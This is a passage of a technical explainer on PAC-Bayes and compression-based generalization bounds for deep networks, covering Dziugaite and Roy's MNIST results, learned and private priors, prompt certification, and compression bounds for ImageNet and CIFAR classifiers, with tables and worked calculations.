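Dziugaite and Roy minimized the bound itself, adjusting all the weights and noise levels together. They trained on 55,000 MNIST images, with the digits grouped into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Their procedure had six steps.

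1. They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. This took 20 passes through the data and left almost no training errors.

2. They centered a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights, with independent noise on each weight. Weight i has its own mean wᵢ and its own variance sᵢ.

3. They centered a Gaussian prior on the random weights from which training had started, w⁰, with the same variance λ for every weight. This is allowed because the starting weights don't depend on the data. It gave much better bounds than a prior centered on zero.

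4. They then adjusted the means and variances for 200,000 steps to minimize the training loss of the noisy network plus the square-root penalty. Each step drew one random set of weights to estimate the gradient. The loss was a smooth function that is never smaller than the error rate, because the error rate itself has no useful gradient. They also had a reason to use the looser penalty here. While a bound is above 100%, the exact version is stuck at its maximum and gives the optimizer no direction, but the square root still does.

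5. They tuned λ as well, although the theorem requires a prior fixed in advance. To pay for this, they restricted λ to the values 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave the j-th value a share of the failure probability equal to 6/(π²j²). These shares add up to 1, so the union bound covers every value on the list.

6. No one can compute the average training error over all possible noise exactly, so they drew 150,000 sets of weights and used the average over those. A further allowance for sampling error added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Finally, they inverted the bound exactly. The bound on the training data can fail with probability 2.5% and the estimate with probability 1%, so the result holds with probability 96.5%.

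For these Gaussians, the KL divergence has a simple formula:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ [ (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ)²/λ + sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) ]

The first term grows with the distance training moved each weight. The remaining terms grow as the noise departs from the prior's, so they mainly penalize precision. A larger λ reduces the penalty for movement and raises the penalty for precision, so a good value has to balance the two. Searching for that value loosens the bound very little. At the optimization's starting value of λ, the union bound adds about 12 to a numerator in the thousands.

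### The results

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, noisy network | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
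| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

The first row shows how the calculation works. The noisy network has a training error of 2.8% and a KL divergence of 5,144, and the logarithmic terms add about 27. Dividing their sum by 54,999 gives c = 0.094. The largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.094 is 0.161, so the true error rate is at most 16.1%. The square-root formula would have given 0.028 + √0.047, or about 24%, so inverting the kl exactly lowers the bound by about a third.

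A KL divergence of 5,144 is about 7,400 bits, while writing out the 471,000 weights at 32 bits each would take 15 million. Locating this region of good networks therefore takes about one bit for every 63 weights, or one bit for every seven training images. The KL divergence also grows slowly with network size. The largest network has five times as many weights as the first, but its KL divergence is only 66% higher.

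On random labels the KL divergence is more than five bits per image, and the bound is vacuous. (The 135.2% is the square-root penalty alone, without the training error.) So this penalty, unlike VC dimension, depends on the labels. But the 135.2% is partly due to a failure of the optimizer. If Q had equaled P, the KL divergence would have been zero, the training error about 50%, and the bound slightly above 50%. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the tuning should ideally have moved toward this solution. Instead it left the training error at 11% and the KL divergence very large.

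Even on true labels, the bounds are about five to seven times the noisy network's test error. One cause is that the noise is independent for each weight. If the network still fits the data when two weights change together but not when either changes alone, independent noise has to be small on both weights to preserve the fit. Dziugaite and Roy suggest correlating the noise within small groups of weights, and also replacing the Gaussian with a distribution that follows the shape of the loss more closely.

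The tuning also took a lot of computation. Dziugaite and Roy used the whole training set at every step, so 200,000 steps meant 200,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the original training. Their experiments covered only one kind of architecture on one easy two-class task.

Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD finds a good solution only if a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds it. Their experiments show that such flat regions exist near the solutions SGD found, and that this is enough to prove some generalization. They do not show that SGD tends to find flat regions, or that a solution outside one would generalize badly, so the bounds do not establish why SGD generalizes.

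### Which network does the bound cover?

The theorem bounds the error of a proxy that redraws its weights for every prediction, and also the average error of networks that draw their weights once and keep them. Given an average of at most 16.1%, no more than half of those networks can have an error rate above 32.2%. The theorem does not bound the error of the network at the center of the distribution, because a Gaussian gives any single setting of the weights a probability of zero.

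The trained network has a test error of 1.8%, against 3.4% for networks drawn from the tuned distribution. It also lies well inside the certified region. Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 sets of weights from each tuned distribution and measured their distance from its center, relative to the noise. For true labels, every draw was farther from the center than the SGD solution was. This makes it seem unlikely that the trained network is much worse than its neighbors, but doesn't rule it out.

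Going from the randomized network back to a fixed one is called derandomization. One simple method is to take a majority vote of the random networks. If the majority is wrong about an input, at least half of the networks are wrong about it, so the majority's error rate is at most twice the networks' average error rate. Doubling the six bounds for true labels gives 32% to 45%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. But the majority vote is a different classifier from the trained network, and estimating it takes many network evaluations per prediction.

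When symmetric noise is added to the weights of a linear classifier, the majority vote of the noisy classifiers agrees with the classifier with the original weights. In *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, Langford and Shawe-Taylor showed that when a weighted sum of features classifies the data by a large margin, a randomized version of it has almost the same training error and an error bound that does not depend on the number of available features. From this they derived a bound for the original classifier.

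For deep networks, the network at the center of the distribution can disagree with the distribution's majority vote, so a proof has to control the noise another way. The spectral-norm bound that Neyshabur and colleagues published in 2017 uses noise so small that it can't change any output by more than the margin allows. The guarantee for the noisy network then carries over to the original. The formula includes a product of spectral norms because the proof limits how much the noise can grow from layer to layer in the worst case. Noise this small requires very precise weights, which make the KL divergence very large, so the bound is vacuous even though it applies to the network people actually use. In 2022 Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj obtained nonvacuous bounds for networks with fixed weights, but only for a particular type with one hidden layer.

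### Many weights, one function

The bound is also loose because different weights can produce exactly the same function. Langford and Caruana had already noted that using these symmetries, which they had not done, would tighten their bound. For instance, reordering the 600 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behavior, and there are 600! such orderings. If the prior treats them all alike, as one centered on zero does, a posterior spread evenly over all of them describes the same randomized classifier with a smaller KL divergence from the prior.

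Dziugaite and Roy prove that the saving is at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries, which is about 3,240 for 600! symmetries. That would be substantial next to a total of 5,144, but they found no practical way to compute the saving. Instead, they centered the prior on the random starting weights, which already single out one ordering that training is unlikely to change much.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, worked on a different symmetry. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged but can change the KL divergence enormously. In a network with a single hidden unit, multiplying the incoming weight by k and dividing the outgoing weight by k makes the KL divergence grow like k². The outgoing weight can then tolerate k times less noise, so flatness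 depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights is used to represent the function.

They therefore look for the scaling of each unit that minimizes the KL divergence. Rescaling is valid even after seeing the data, because it changes only the posterior, and the rescaled posterior produces the same random functions as before. For a Gaussian prior centered on zero, they prove that the best choice of scales is unique and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it.

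Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional network for CIFAR10 with 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. Rescaling typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, as expected when the penalty is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. It also made some vacuous bounds nonvacuous.

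The method does not give a bound for the deterministic network. Its optimality proof assumes a prior centered on zero, but Dziugaite and Roy's prior is centered elsewhere, so these results don't imply that the method would also halve their 16.1% bound. Rescaling by fixed factors recovers only part of the possible improvement. The ideal calculation would compare distributions over functions, or at least over the products of weights along each path through the network, but the product of two Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and the KL divergence between such distributions rarely has a usable formula.

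### A claimed bound for unmodified networks

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* derives its bound without PAC-Bayes. It divides the input space into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. The bound is the network's training error plus a penalty that depends on these counts. The stated assumptions are that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, that the loss is bounded, and that the regions were chosen without reference to the network or its training data.

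The paper reports bounds for 30 ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights, exactly as their developers released them. ConvNext Large, for example, has a training error of 3.8% and a test error of 15.6%. Its bound at 95% confidence is 40.5% with randomly placed regions and 30.3% with regions fitted to the ImageNet validation images.

This cannot be correct for networks trained on the same images, though it would settle the problem of proxy models for image classifiers if it were. For a given set of regions, every network gets the same penalty, about 37 percentage points for the random regions and 26 for the fitted ones. A lookup table that stored every training image with its label, and guessed on all other images, would have zero training error. The theorem would then limit its true error rate to about 37%, but it would actually be wrong about 99.9% of the time on 1,000 equally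 common classes. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on randomly labeled ImageNet images is a real counterexample, because its bound would be about 41% even though nobody can predict random labels on new images.

The mistake is in the step of the proof that replaces the trained network with a fixed one and then treats the training images in each region as fresh random draws. This is valid only if the network was chosen without using those images. In that case they are a test set, and with 1.28 million images the simple bound from Hoeffding's inequality has a margin of about 0.1 percentage points.

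## Do priors learned from data beat a held-out test?

The penalty in Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds was large because they centered their prior on random weights, which contain no information about the task. A prior centered on a partly trained network would be much closer to the posterior. The PAC-Bayes theorem allows such a prior if the examples used to train it are excluded when computing the bound. Researchers have used this method to certify error rates within a percentage point of the measured ones. But a test-set bound also relies on examples held out from training, which raises the question of whether the theorem adds anything to an ordinary test.

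### Splitting the sample

Only one step in the theorem's proof needs the prior to be independent of the data. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) points out that the basic inequality holds even for a prior that depends on the data. Independence is needed to bound the average of exp(φ) under the prior, because this step assumes that the sample had no influence on the prior. If the prior depends on only some of the examples, the step still works for the rest.

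1. Divide the n examples at random into a prior set and a bound set, with m examples in the bound set.
2. Train a network on the prior set, and center the prior P₁ on its weights.
3. Start the posterior Q at the prior, and tune it on all n examples.
4. Measure the posterior's average error on the bound set, r₂(Q), and apply the theorem to those m examples.

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

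kl( r₂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

A better prior reduces the KL divergence in the bound's numerator, but the examples used to train the prior no longer count in the denominator. Giving half of the data to the prior helps only if the numerator falls by more than half. The first network in Dziugaite and Roy's table was trained on 55,000 images and has a KL divergence of 5,144 and a bound of 16.1%. If half of the images went to the prior and the KL divergence fell to 500, with the same training error, the bound would be about 7%. If the KL divergence fell only to 2,600, the bound would hardly change.

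### Priors that use every example

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes two ways to let the prior depend on the data without a split. One is to fix a list of priors in advance and take a union bound over the list, as Dziugaite and Roy did for the prior's variance. The other uses differential privacy, which computer scientists developed for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's records. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε.

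A prior chosen in this way depends very little on any single example, so it mostly reflects the distribution the examples came from. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, proved that the theorem then holds for the full sample, with two extra terms:

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, an ε of 0.1 adds 0.006 to the right side. An ε of 1 adds 0.51, more than five times the right side in the 16.1% bound. The prior can therefore learn only a little from the data.

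Dziugaite and Roy chose the prior's center by drawing weights at random, with a probability density proportional to exp(−τ × training loss). A larger τ favors weights that fit the data better, but ε grows in proportion to τ/n. Nobody can sample exactly from this distribution for a neural network, so they used SGD with added noise, which approaches it in the long run. They proved that getting close to a private prior is enough for the bound to hold, but they had to assume that their algorithm would get close and could not measure whether it had.

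On MNIST, their bound was 21%, 35% and 65% for classifiers with test errors of 12%, 7% and 6%, respectively. The bound rose as the classifier improved, partly because the KL divergence was hard to estimate. It was still tighter than an earlier bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, which depends on τ and the sample size but not on the labels. That bound was 26% for the first classifier and vacuous for the other two, because it would also have to hold for random labels.

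### Certificates close to the measured error

Simple splitting gave much better results. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained the prior's center on half of the 60,000 MNIST images and, for CIFAR10, on 50% or 70% of the 50,000 images. They then tuned a Gaussian posterior on all the training images by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, and computed the certificate on the images not used to train the prior. The table gives the lowest certificate they found in each setting, at 96.5% confidence. All the networks choose among ten classes.

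| Network | Data for the prior | Test error at the prior's center | Test error of the noisy network | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 87.92% | 9.21% | 31.55% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 94.78% | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR10, 15 layers | 50% | 16.88% | 16.86% | 19.54% |
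| CIFAR10, 15 layers | 70% | 14.90% | 14.75% | 16.67% |

For the fully connected network, learning the prior cut the KL divergence from about 8,300 to a few dozen. It also made the network more accurate, because minimizing the bound with a random prior keeps the posterior too close to useless weights to fit the data well.

The published certificates appear to be slightly too low. The convolutional MNIST network has an error of 1.27% on 30,000 images, which gives a bound of at least 1.57% even if the KL divergence is zero, but its published certificate is 1.55%. The numbers fit if the calculation divided by all 60,000 images instead of the 30,000 that the prior had not seen. Correcting this would raise the learned-prior certificates in the table by about one percentage point at most, leaving them far better than those with random priors. A follow-up, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic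 Neural Networks* (2021), reports consistently tight certificates on six classification data sets.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, found the same improvement. For a fully connected MNIST network with a random prior, they obtained an average test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. Using 70% of the data to learn the prior reduced these to 2.2% and 3.1%. They could not reproduce a 2.3% bound reported in 2019 for a random prior. The 31.55% in the table agrees with their result, and it comes from a team that includes two of the researchers behind the 2019 report.

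On CIFAR10, they certified an error rate of at most about 23% for a randomized version of ResNet-20, a standard image network. Its test error was about 20%, compared with 16% after ordinary training. For every network they tested, the bound and the test error kept falling until they used about 90% of the data to learn the prior.

### Is it a held-out test in disguise?

Learning the prior from 90% of the data looks much like the usual split into training and test data, and the tuned posterior in the table is hardly more accurate than the network at the prior's center. If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero, and the theorem becomes a test-set bound with an unnecessary extra term, ln(2√m).

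A test-set bound would have been tighter. Suppose the network at the center of the convolutional MNIST prior has the same 1.04% error rate on the 30,000 remaining images as on the test set. A test-set bound at the same confidence would then be about 1.2%, compared with the certificate of 1.55%. It would also apply to an ordinary network with fixed weights rather than a randomized one. For CIFAR10, with 70% of the data used to learn the prior, the same calculation gives a test-set bound of about 15.5%, compared with a certificate of 16.67%. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that anyone who only wants the tightest bound should train on most of the data and hold back a small fraction for a test.

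PAC-Bayes has the advantage that the certified network can learn from every example, whereas a test-set bound does not cover a network retrained on the held-out data. This advantage matters little when data are plentiful. In the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, ordinary training with 4% or 5% of the data set aside gave test errors of 0.92% for the convolutional MNIST network and 14.13% for the CIFAR10 network. Both errors are lower than those of the certified networks, which had used all the data.

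PAC-Bayes bounds also remain valid after a lot of model selection. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose the learning rates, noise levels and other settings that gave the lowest certificate, without a separate validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, lower certificates were associated with lower test errors. Choosing among C settings adds ln C to the numerator of the bound. Even 42 million settings would add 17.6, which would raise the 1.55% certificate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

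However, a test-set bound also needs only an extra ln C to cover a choice among C candidates, so it handles this kind of selection just as well. PAC-Bayes has an advantage when the choice is from a continuum, where there is no finite C to put into a union bound. Its guarantee holds for every posterior at once, including one found by gradient descent on the bound itself.

### Guarantees from thirty examples

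PAC-Bayes should be most competitive when there are too few examples to spare any for a test. Foong and three coauthors checked this on artificial problems with 30 or 60 examples, in which a classifier sorts points on a line into two classes. To find out how tight each kind of bound could be in principle, they trained neural networks on 80,000 practice problems to choose the prior and posterior, and in some cases the form of the bound. They did the same for classifiers certified by a test set and compared the results on 1,024 new problems.

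The best PAC-Bayes bounds, with 40% of the examples in the prior set, were slightly tighter than any test-set bound computed from the kl formula. The exact binomial test-set bound was even tighter. But at the same 40% split, the classifiers trained for test-set bounds had about twice the true error of those trained for PAC-Bayes.

The PAC-Bayes guarantee is weaker partly because small terms in the formulas matter when m is small. Suppose a classifier makes one error on 18 held-out examples. At 90% confidence, the exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 20% on its error rate, the kl formula gives 24%, and the PAC-Bayes theorem gives 35% even with a KL divergence of zero. Foong and coauthors proved that the standard PAC-Bayes proof can do no better on average than the kl formula without the extra logarithm, whichever function it uses to compare the two error rates. Matching the binomial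 bound would therefore require a new kind of proof.

### What does the bound explain?

Dziugaite and colleagues defend learned priors mainly as a way to understand why training works, which a held-out test cannot explain. A bound with a learned prior also depends on how well part of the data predicts the weights reached by training on all of it.

They proved that using the data in this way can be essential. For a fixed training method, the data-independent prior with the smallest expected KL divergence is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. A prior that uses the data can do better than this average, even though computing the average requires complete knowledge of the data distribution. Their example adapts Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, whose weights accumulate noise from the training examples. The classifier sees 100 examples once each, and the step size for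 the t-th example is 1/t, so the first 24 examples contribute 98% of the variance of the noise in the final weights.

That noise cannot be predicted without those examples, and even the ideal data-independent prior gives an expected bound above 100%. A prior learned from the first 24 examples gives an expected bound of about 15%, although only 76 examples remain for computing it.

Dziugaite and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained one network on all the data and another on only the first part. Both networks started with the same weights and saw the same early images in the same order. Sharing the early images made the final weights much more predictable. Once the prior had 40% of the data, its center was as close to the final weights as it would have been if fresh images had replaced the missing ones.

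With priors of this kind, they proved an upper bound of about 11% on the error rate of a convolutional MNIST classifier with random noise added to the weights SGD had found. The best earlier bound for that architecture, obtained by compression, was 46%. Their bound became looser when they kept training to reduce the training error further. They suggest that the extra training moves the weights in ways the prior cannot predict.

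This explains only part of why the network generalizes. A small KL divergence shows that tuning on the bound set has not moved the posterior far from the prior, so the posterior's errors on the bound set are representative of its errors on new images. It doesn't explain why the network at the prior's center was already accurate, which the bound set only measures, as a test set would. The more data is used to train the prior, the more of the network's accuracy the bound leaves unexplained. With a random prior, none of the accuracy is merely measured in this way, but the certificates in the table are then 31.55% and 21.65%.

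### Priors for prompts

Researchers now use informative priors to certify prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. The model's weights stay fixed, and an optimizer searches for the best text. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can supply the prior. If the posterior is a single prompt, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that prompt's probability, as in the code-length bound. In 2023 Akinwande and colleagues used such a prior to get bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for image-classification prompts, but they had thousands of examples.

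*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies the method to between 150 and 300 examples. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was used to decide whether online comments were hate speech. An automatic search looked for the prompt with the lowest bound at 90% confidence. The prior was the probability of the prompt given some introductory text, and the researchers compared three such texts.

| Introductory text | Prompt found | KL divergence | Test error | Bound |
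|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | 44.5 | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| Handwritten description of the task | "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Text optimized on earlier prompts | "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | 28.9 | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The handwritten text gave the best bound, even after adjusting for the different numbers of comments each figure was based on. A search for accuracy alone found a 30-word prompt with a lower training error (8.7%), a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 163%. This is what one would expect if the penalty prevents overfitting, but the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

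The prior may also not have been independent of the data. The researchers obtained the optimized text by maximizing the probability of prompts from an earlier search on the same task. They do not report whether that search used separate comments, and if it didn't, the 69.5% is not a valid bound. The comments had also been public for years before the experiment, so Gemini may have trained on them. If it did, they were not fresh examples for any of the three bounds.

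A held-out test would probably have given a better guarantee here too. The best prompt misclassified 13% of 160 comments. If the search had used 80 of them, and the prompt it chose had misclassified 13% of the other 80, the simple test-set bound would have been about 25% at the same confidence. A search with half as many comments might find a worse prompt, but that prompt could misclassify as many as 34% of the other 80 before the test-set bound rose to 46.8%.

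## How does compressing a network yield a bound?

Bounds with learned priors leave much of a network's accuracy unexplained. The code-length bound can cover all of training, and it applies to a single network with fixed weights. Its penalty grows with the number of bits needed to describe the network, and a full description of even a small image classifier takes thousands of times too many bits for a nonvacuous bound. Researchers therefore look for a second network that fits the training data nearly as well but has a much shorter description.

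### Ways to shorten the description

LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for reading digits, has 431,000 weights, which take up 13.8 million bits at 32 bits each. Pruning sets most of the weights to zero and retrains the rest. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) pruned all but 1.5% of LeNet-5's weights, leaving about 6,500. A description of the pruned network must also include the positions of the remaining weights, at up to 7.5 bits each.

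Quantization rounds the remaining weights to a short list of shared values, called a codebook. With 16 values in the codebook, each weight's value takes 4 bits instead of 32, so recording its position can take more bits than recording its value. The description must also include the codebook, which is short. Together these steps reduced LeNet-5 to 8.1 KB (with 8,192 bits to the kilobyte), about 1/200 of its original size. If some codebook values are more common than others, a variable-length code can save more bits by giving them shorter codewords. The average then falls to about −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ bits per weight, where pₖ is the fraction of weights with the k-th value.

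Convolutional networks also share weights by design. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so the description includes the filter only once. The first layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, has 1,728 weights when its inputs are CIFAR-10 images. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have 201 million.

A different approach is to restrict training from the start. Let θ₀ be the D random starting weights, and let P be a random matrix with D rows and only d columns. Training adjusts a list w of d numbers, and the network's weights are

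θ = θ₀ + Pw

Anyone who knows the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and P, so only w adds to the code length. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced this kind of training to measure how hard a task is. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the restricted network reaches a set level of performance, by convention 90% of what ordinary training achieves.

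Training in a random subspace can succeed because good weight settings are plentiful. In three dimensions, a random plane almost always crosses a given line, although a random line almost always misses it. If the good settings fill all but ten of the D dimensions of the weight space, a random ten-dimensional subspace will typically meet them, however large D is.

### What has to be fixed in advance

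Researchers must fix the code, like the shares of the failure probability, before they see the training data. Otherwise they could give a one-bit description to any network, even one that had memorized random labels.

Once the code is fixed, the search for a short description can use the training data in any way, because the bound covers every network the code can describe. But the description must include every choice that depended on the data. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) searched over up to 720 combinations of settings, including the number of dimensions and the size of the codebook. Recording which combination they picked takes ten bits.

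Some subspaces would take far too many bits to describe. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) extracts the subspace from the network's own training run instead of choosing it at random. This reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of ten and gives almost the same accuracy as ordinary training. But the subspace then depends on the training data, and describing it would take D numbers for each of its dimensions.

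### Compression from noise stability

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, gave a reason why trained networks are compressible. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a trained VGG-19, with 10% of the input's length, and found that it faded rapidly as it passed through the later layers. This happens when a layer amplifies real inputs much more than it amplifies random vectors. They measured this with the layer cushion, the largest number μ for which

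‖Ax‖ ≥ μ ‖A‖_F ‖x‖

for every input x that the layer receives during a pass through the training data. Here A is the layer's weight matrix, and ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

To compress a layer with weight matrix A, the algorithm generates k random matrices of +1s and −1s before using the data. For each random matrix, it computes the sum of the products of its entries with the corresponding entries of A. Multiplying each random matrix by its sum and averaging the results gives an approximation of A, so k numbers replace all the weights in the layer. The approximation error behaves like Gaussian noise, which the later layers suppress. Larger cushions allow a smaller k.

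If the compressed network has q numbers with r possible values each, its risk is at most the original network's training loss plus a penalty of order √(q log r / n). This training loss also counts correct answers with a small margin as errors, because compression can change the outputs.

This improved greatly on the spectral-norm bounds, which assume that each later layer stretches an error as much as it can. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the best earlier norm bound had about 10¹⁵ in place of q. In the new bound, several of the large later layers needed only 1% to 3% of their original number of weights. The bound also kept falling, as the test error did, after the training error had almost reached zero.

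But the bound was still vacuous. One early layer needed 3.5 million numbers, nearly six times as many as it has weights. With 50,000 training images, √(3,500,000 / 50,000) is more than 8, so this layer alone gives a penalty of over 800 percentage points. These counts also omit the constants and the dependence on depth. In the version for fully connected networks, one omitted factor is 72 times the square of the number of layers, or about 26,000 for 19 layers.

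The theorem also covers only the compressed network. Compression preserves the original network's outputs on the training images, but the two networks might differ on other images. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the bounds to the original network, although this does not in itself make them smaller.

### The first bound for ImageNet classifiers

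Zhou and colleagues obtained a nonvacuous bound for ImageNet by compressing a network with standard tools and counting the bits in the result. They started with MobileNet 0.5, a 5.93 MB network designed for phones, because their approach did not work for larger networks such as AlexNet.

1. They pruned 67% of the weights, retraining as they went. The pruned network classified 60% of the validation images correctly.

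2. They quantized the remaining weights with a separate codebook for each layer, using 5 or 6 bits per weight. This brought the description down to 452 KB.

3. They added Gaussian noise to the weights at every prediction. As in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, weights that tolerate noise need fewer bits, and this saved 102 KB. The noise lowered the training accuracy from 67% to 65%.

A reader can check the resulting bound by hand. The effective size of 350 KB is 2.87 million bits, and multiplying by ln 2 gives 1.99 million. Dividing by the 1.28 million training images gives 1.55. The terms for δ and for the choice of settings are small enough to ignore. With a training error of 35%, the square-root formula gives 0.35 + √(1.55/2), or 123%, which is vacuous. The exact form bounds the error by the largest p for which kl(0.35‖p) is at most 1.55, which is 0.965. Zhou and colleagues used a bound by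 Olivier Catoni that gives the same answer here, and certified an error rate of at most 96.5% with 95% confidence.

The measured error was about 40%, and random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 99.9%. So the certificate shows little more than that the network learned something general. Most of the looseness comes from the code length. Even with no training errors, a code this long would give a bound of 79%. Zhou and colleagues suggest aiming for a network with 10% training error and 30% test error, compressed to 30 KB. By the same calculation, its bound would be about 32%.

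They also obtained an error bound of 98.6% for SqueezeNet, a network that other researchers had already compressed to 0.47 MB. This bound needed no retraining or noise, so it applies to the compressed network as published.

### Quantized training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues replaced pruning with training in a random subspace. They quantized the d coordinates to a few levels, then trained the coordinates and the levels together for another 30 passes through the data, so that the network could adapt to the rounding. With m levels, the description takes at most about

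d × (average bits per coordinate) + m × (16 + log₂ d)

bits, where the second term covers the codebook and the frequencies needed for the variable-length code.

Their best CIFAR-10 network has 3,500 coordinates with seven levels each. Seven levels take at most 2.8 bits per coordinate, so the coordinates need about 9,800 bits and the codebook about 200. The total is 1.2 KB, or one bit for every five training images. The next table gives their bounds at 95% confidence, together with bounds from the same procedure with pruning in place of the random subspace. (SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, FashionMNIST has pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

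| Data set | Coordinates | Size | Bound | Size with pruning | Bound with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 6.5 KB | 47.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 3.5 KB | 54.9% |
| SVHN | 3,500 | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 4.3 KB | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 57.8 KB | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 50.7 KB | 99.9% |

For ImageNet, they compressed a network called MobileViT to 46.3 KB, about an eighth of the size Zhou and colleagues had reached. The bound improved only from 96.5% to 93.5%. (The paper's text also gives the new bound as 94.1%.) All the experiments together took about 8,000 GPU hours.

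Lotfi and colleagues also tried priors learned from part of the data. The bounds were much lower, at 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet, but the best number of coordinates was always zero. So the best certified network was the prior itself, and the bound was in effect a held-out test. They argue that only bounds without learned priors help explain generalization.

### What the bounds said about transfer and symmetry

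In transfer learning, a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for training on another. The code can use the pretrained weights as θ₀ without lengthening the description, because they do not depend on the new task's training data. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The description shrank only from 1.2 KB to 1.0 KB, so most of the improvement came from a better fit to the training data. The published sizes and bounds imply that the training error fell from about 32% to about 14%. As with learned priors, the bound does not explain why the starting point was so useful.

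Symmetry had a similar effect when it matched the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared two networks with about 1.45 million weights each, one built to respect rotations of the image. On rotated digits, that network was more compressible and had a smaller upper bound on its error. On upright digits, its advantage disappeared. A convolutional network had a smaller bound than a fully connected one of equal size on CIFAR-10, but a larger bound after the researchers shuffled the pixels. A smaller upper bound doesn't strictly prove a lower error rate, although the paper says that the rotation-respecting network "provably" generalizes better. Still, the bounds in these cases changed as one would expect the errors to.

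With random labels, every bound was 100%. This had to happen, because a short description of a network that fits the labels is also a short description of the labels, and random labels have no short description. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take up 20.3 KB, or 3.3 bits per image. If a network fits random labels perfectly and its description is that long, the exact form of the bound gives 90%, which is the network's true error rate. The real labels are far more regular, so the best network and a record of its mistakes together encode them in 8.6 KB.

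These guarantees do not depend on the noise in SGD, which has been proposed as the reason networks generalize. Training on the whole data set at every step gave a bound of 11.2% on MNIST, compared with 11.6% for SGD. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the bounds were 75.3% with whole-data-set training and 74.7% with SGD.

Larger networks usually generalize better, but their bounds were worse because their compressed size grew slowly with width. The best CIFAR-10 bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than there were training images. *Requential Coding* (2026), which uses a different kind of code, has since reported bounds for language models that improve with model size.

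### The cost in accuracy

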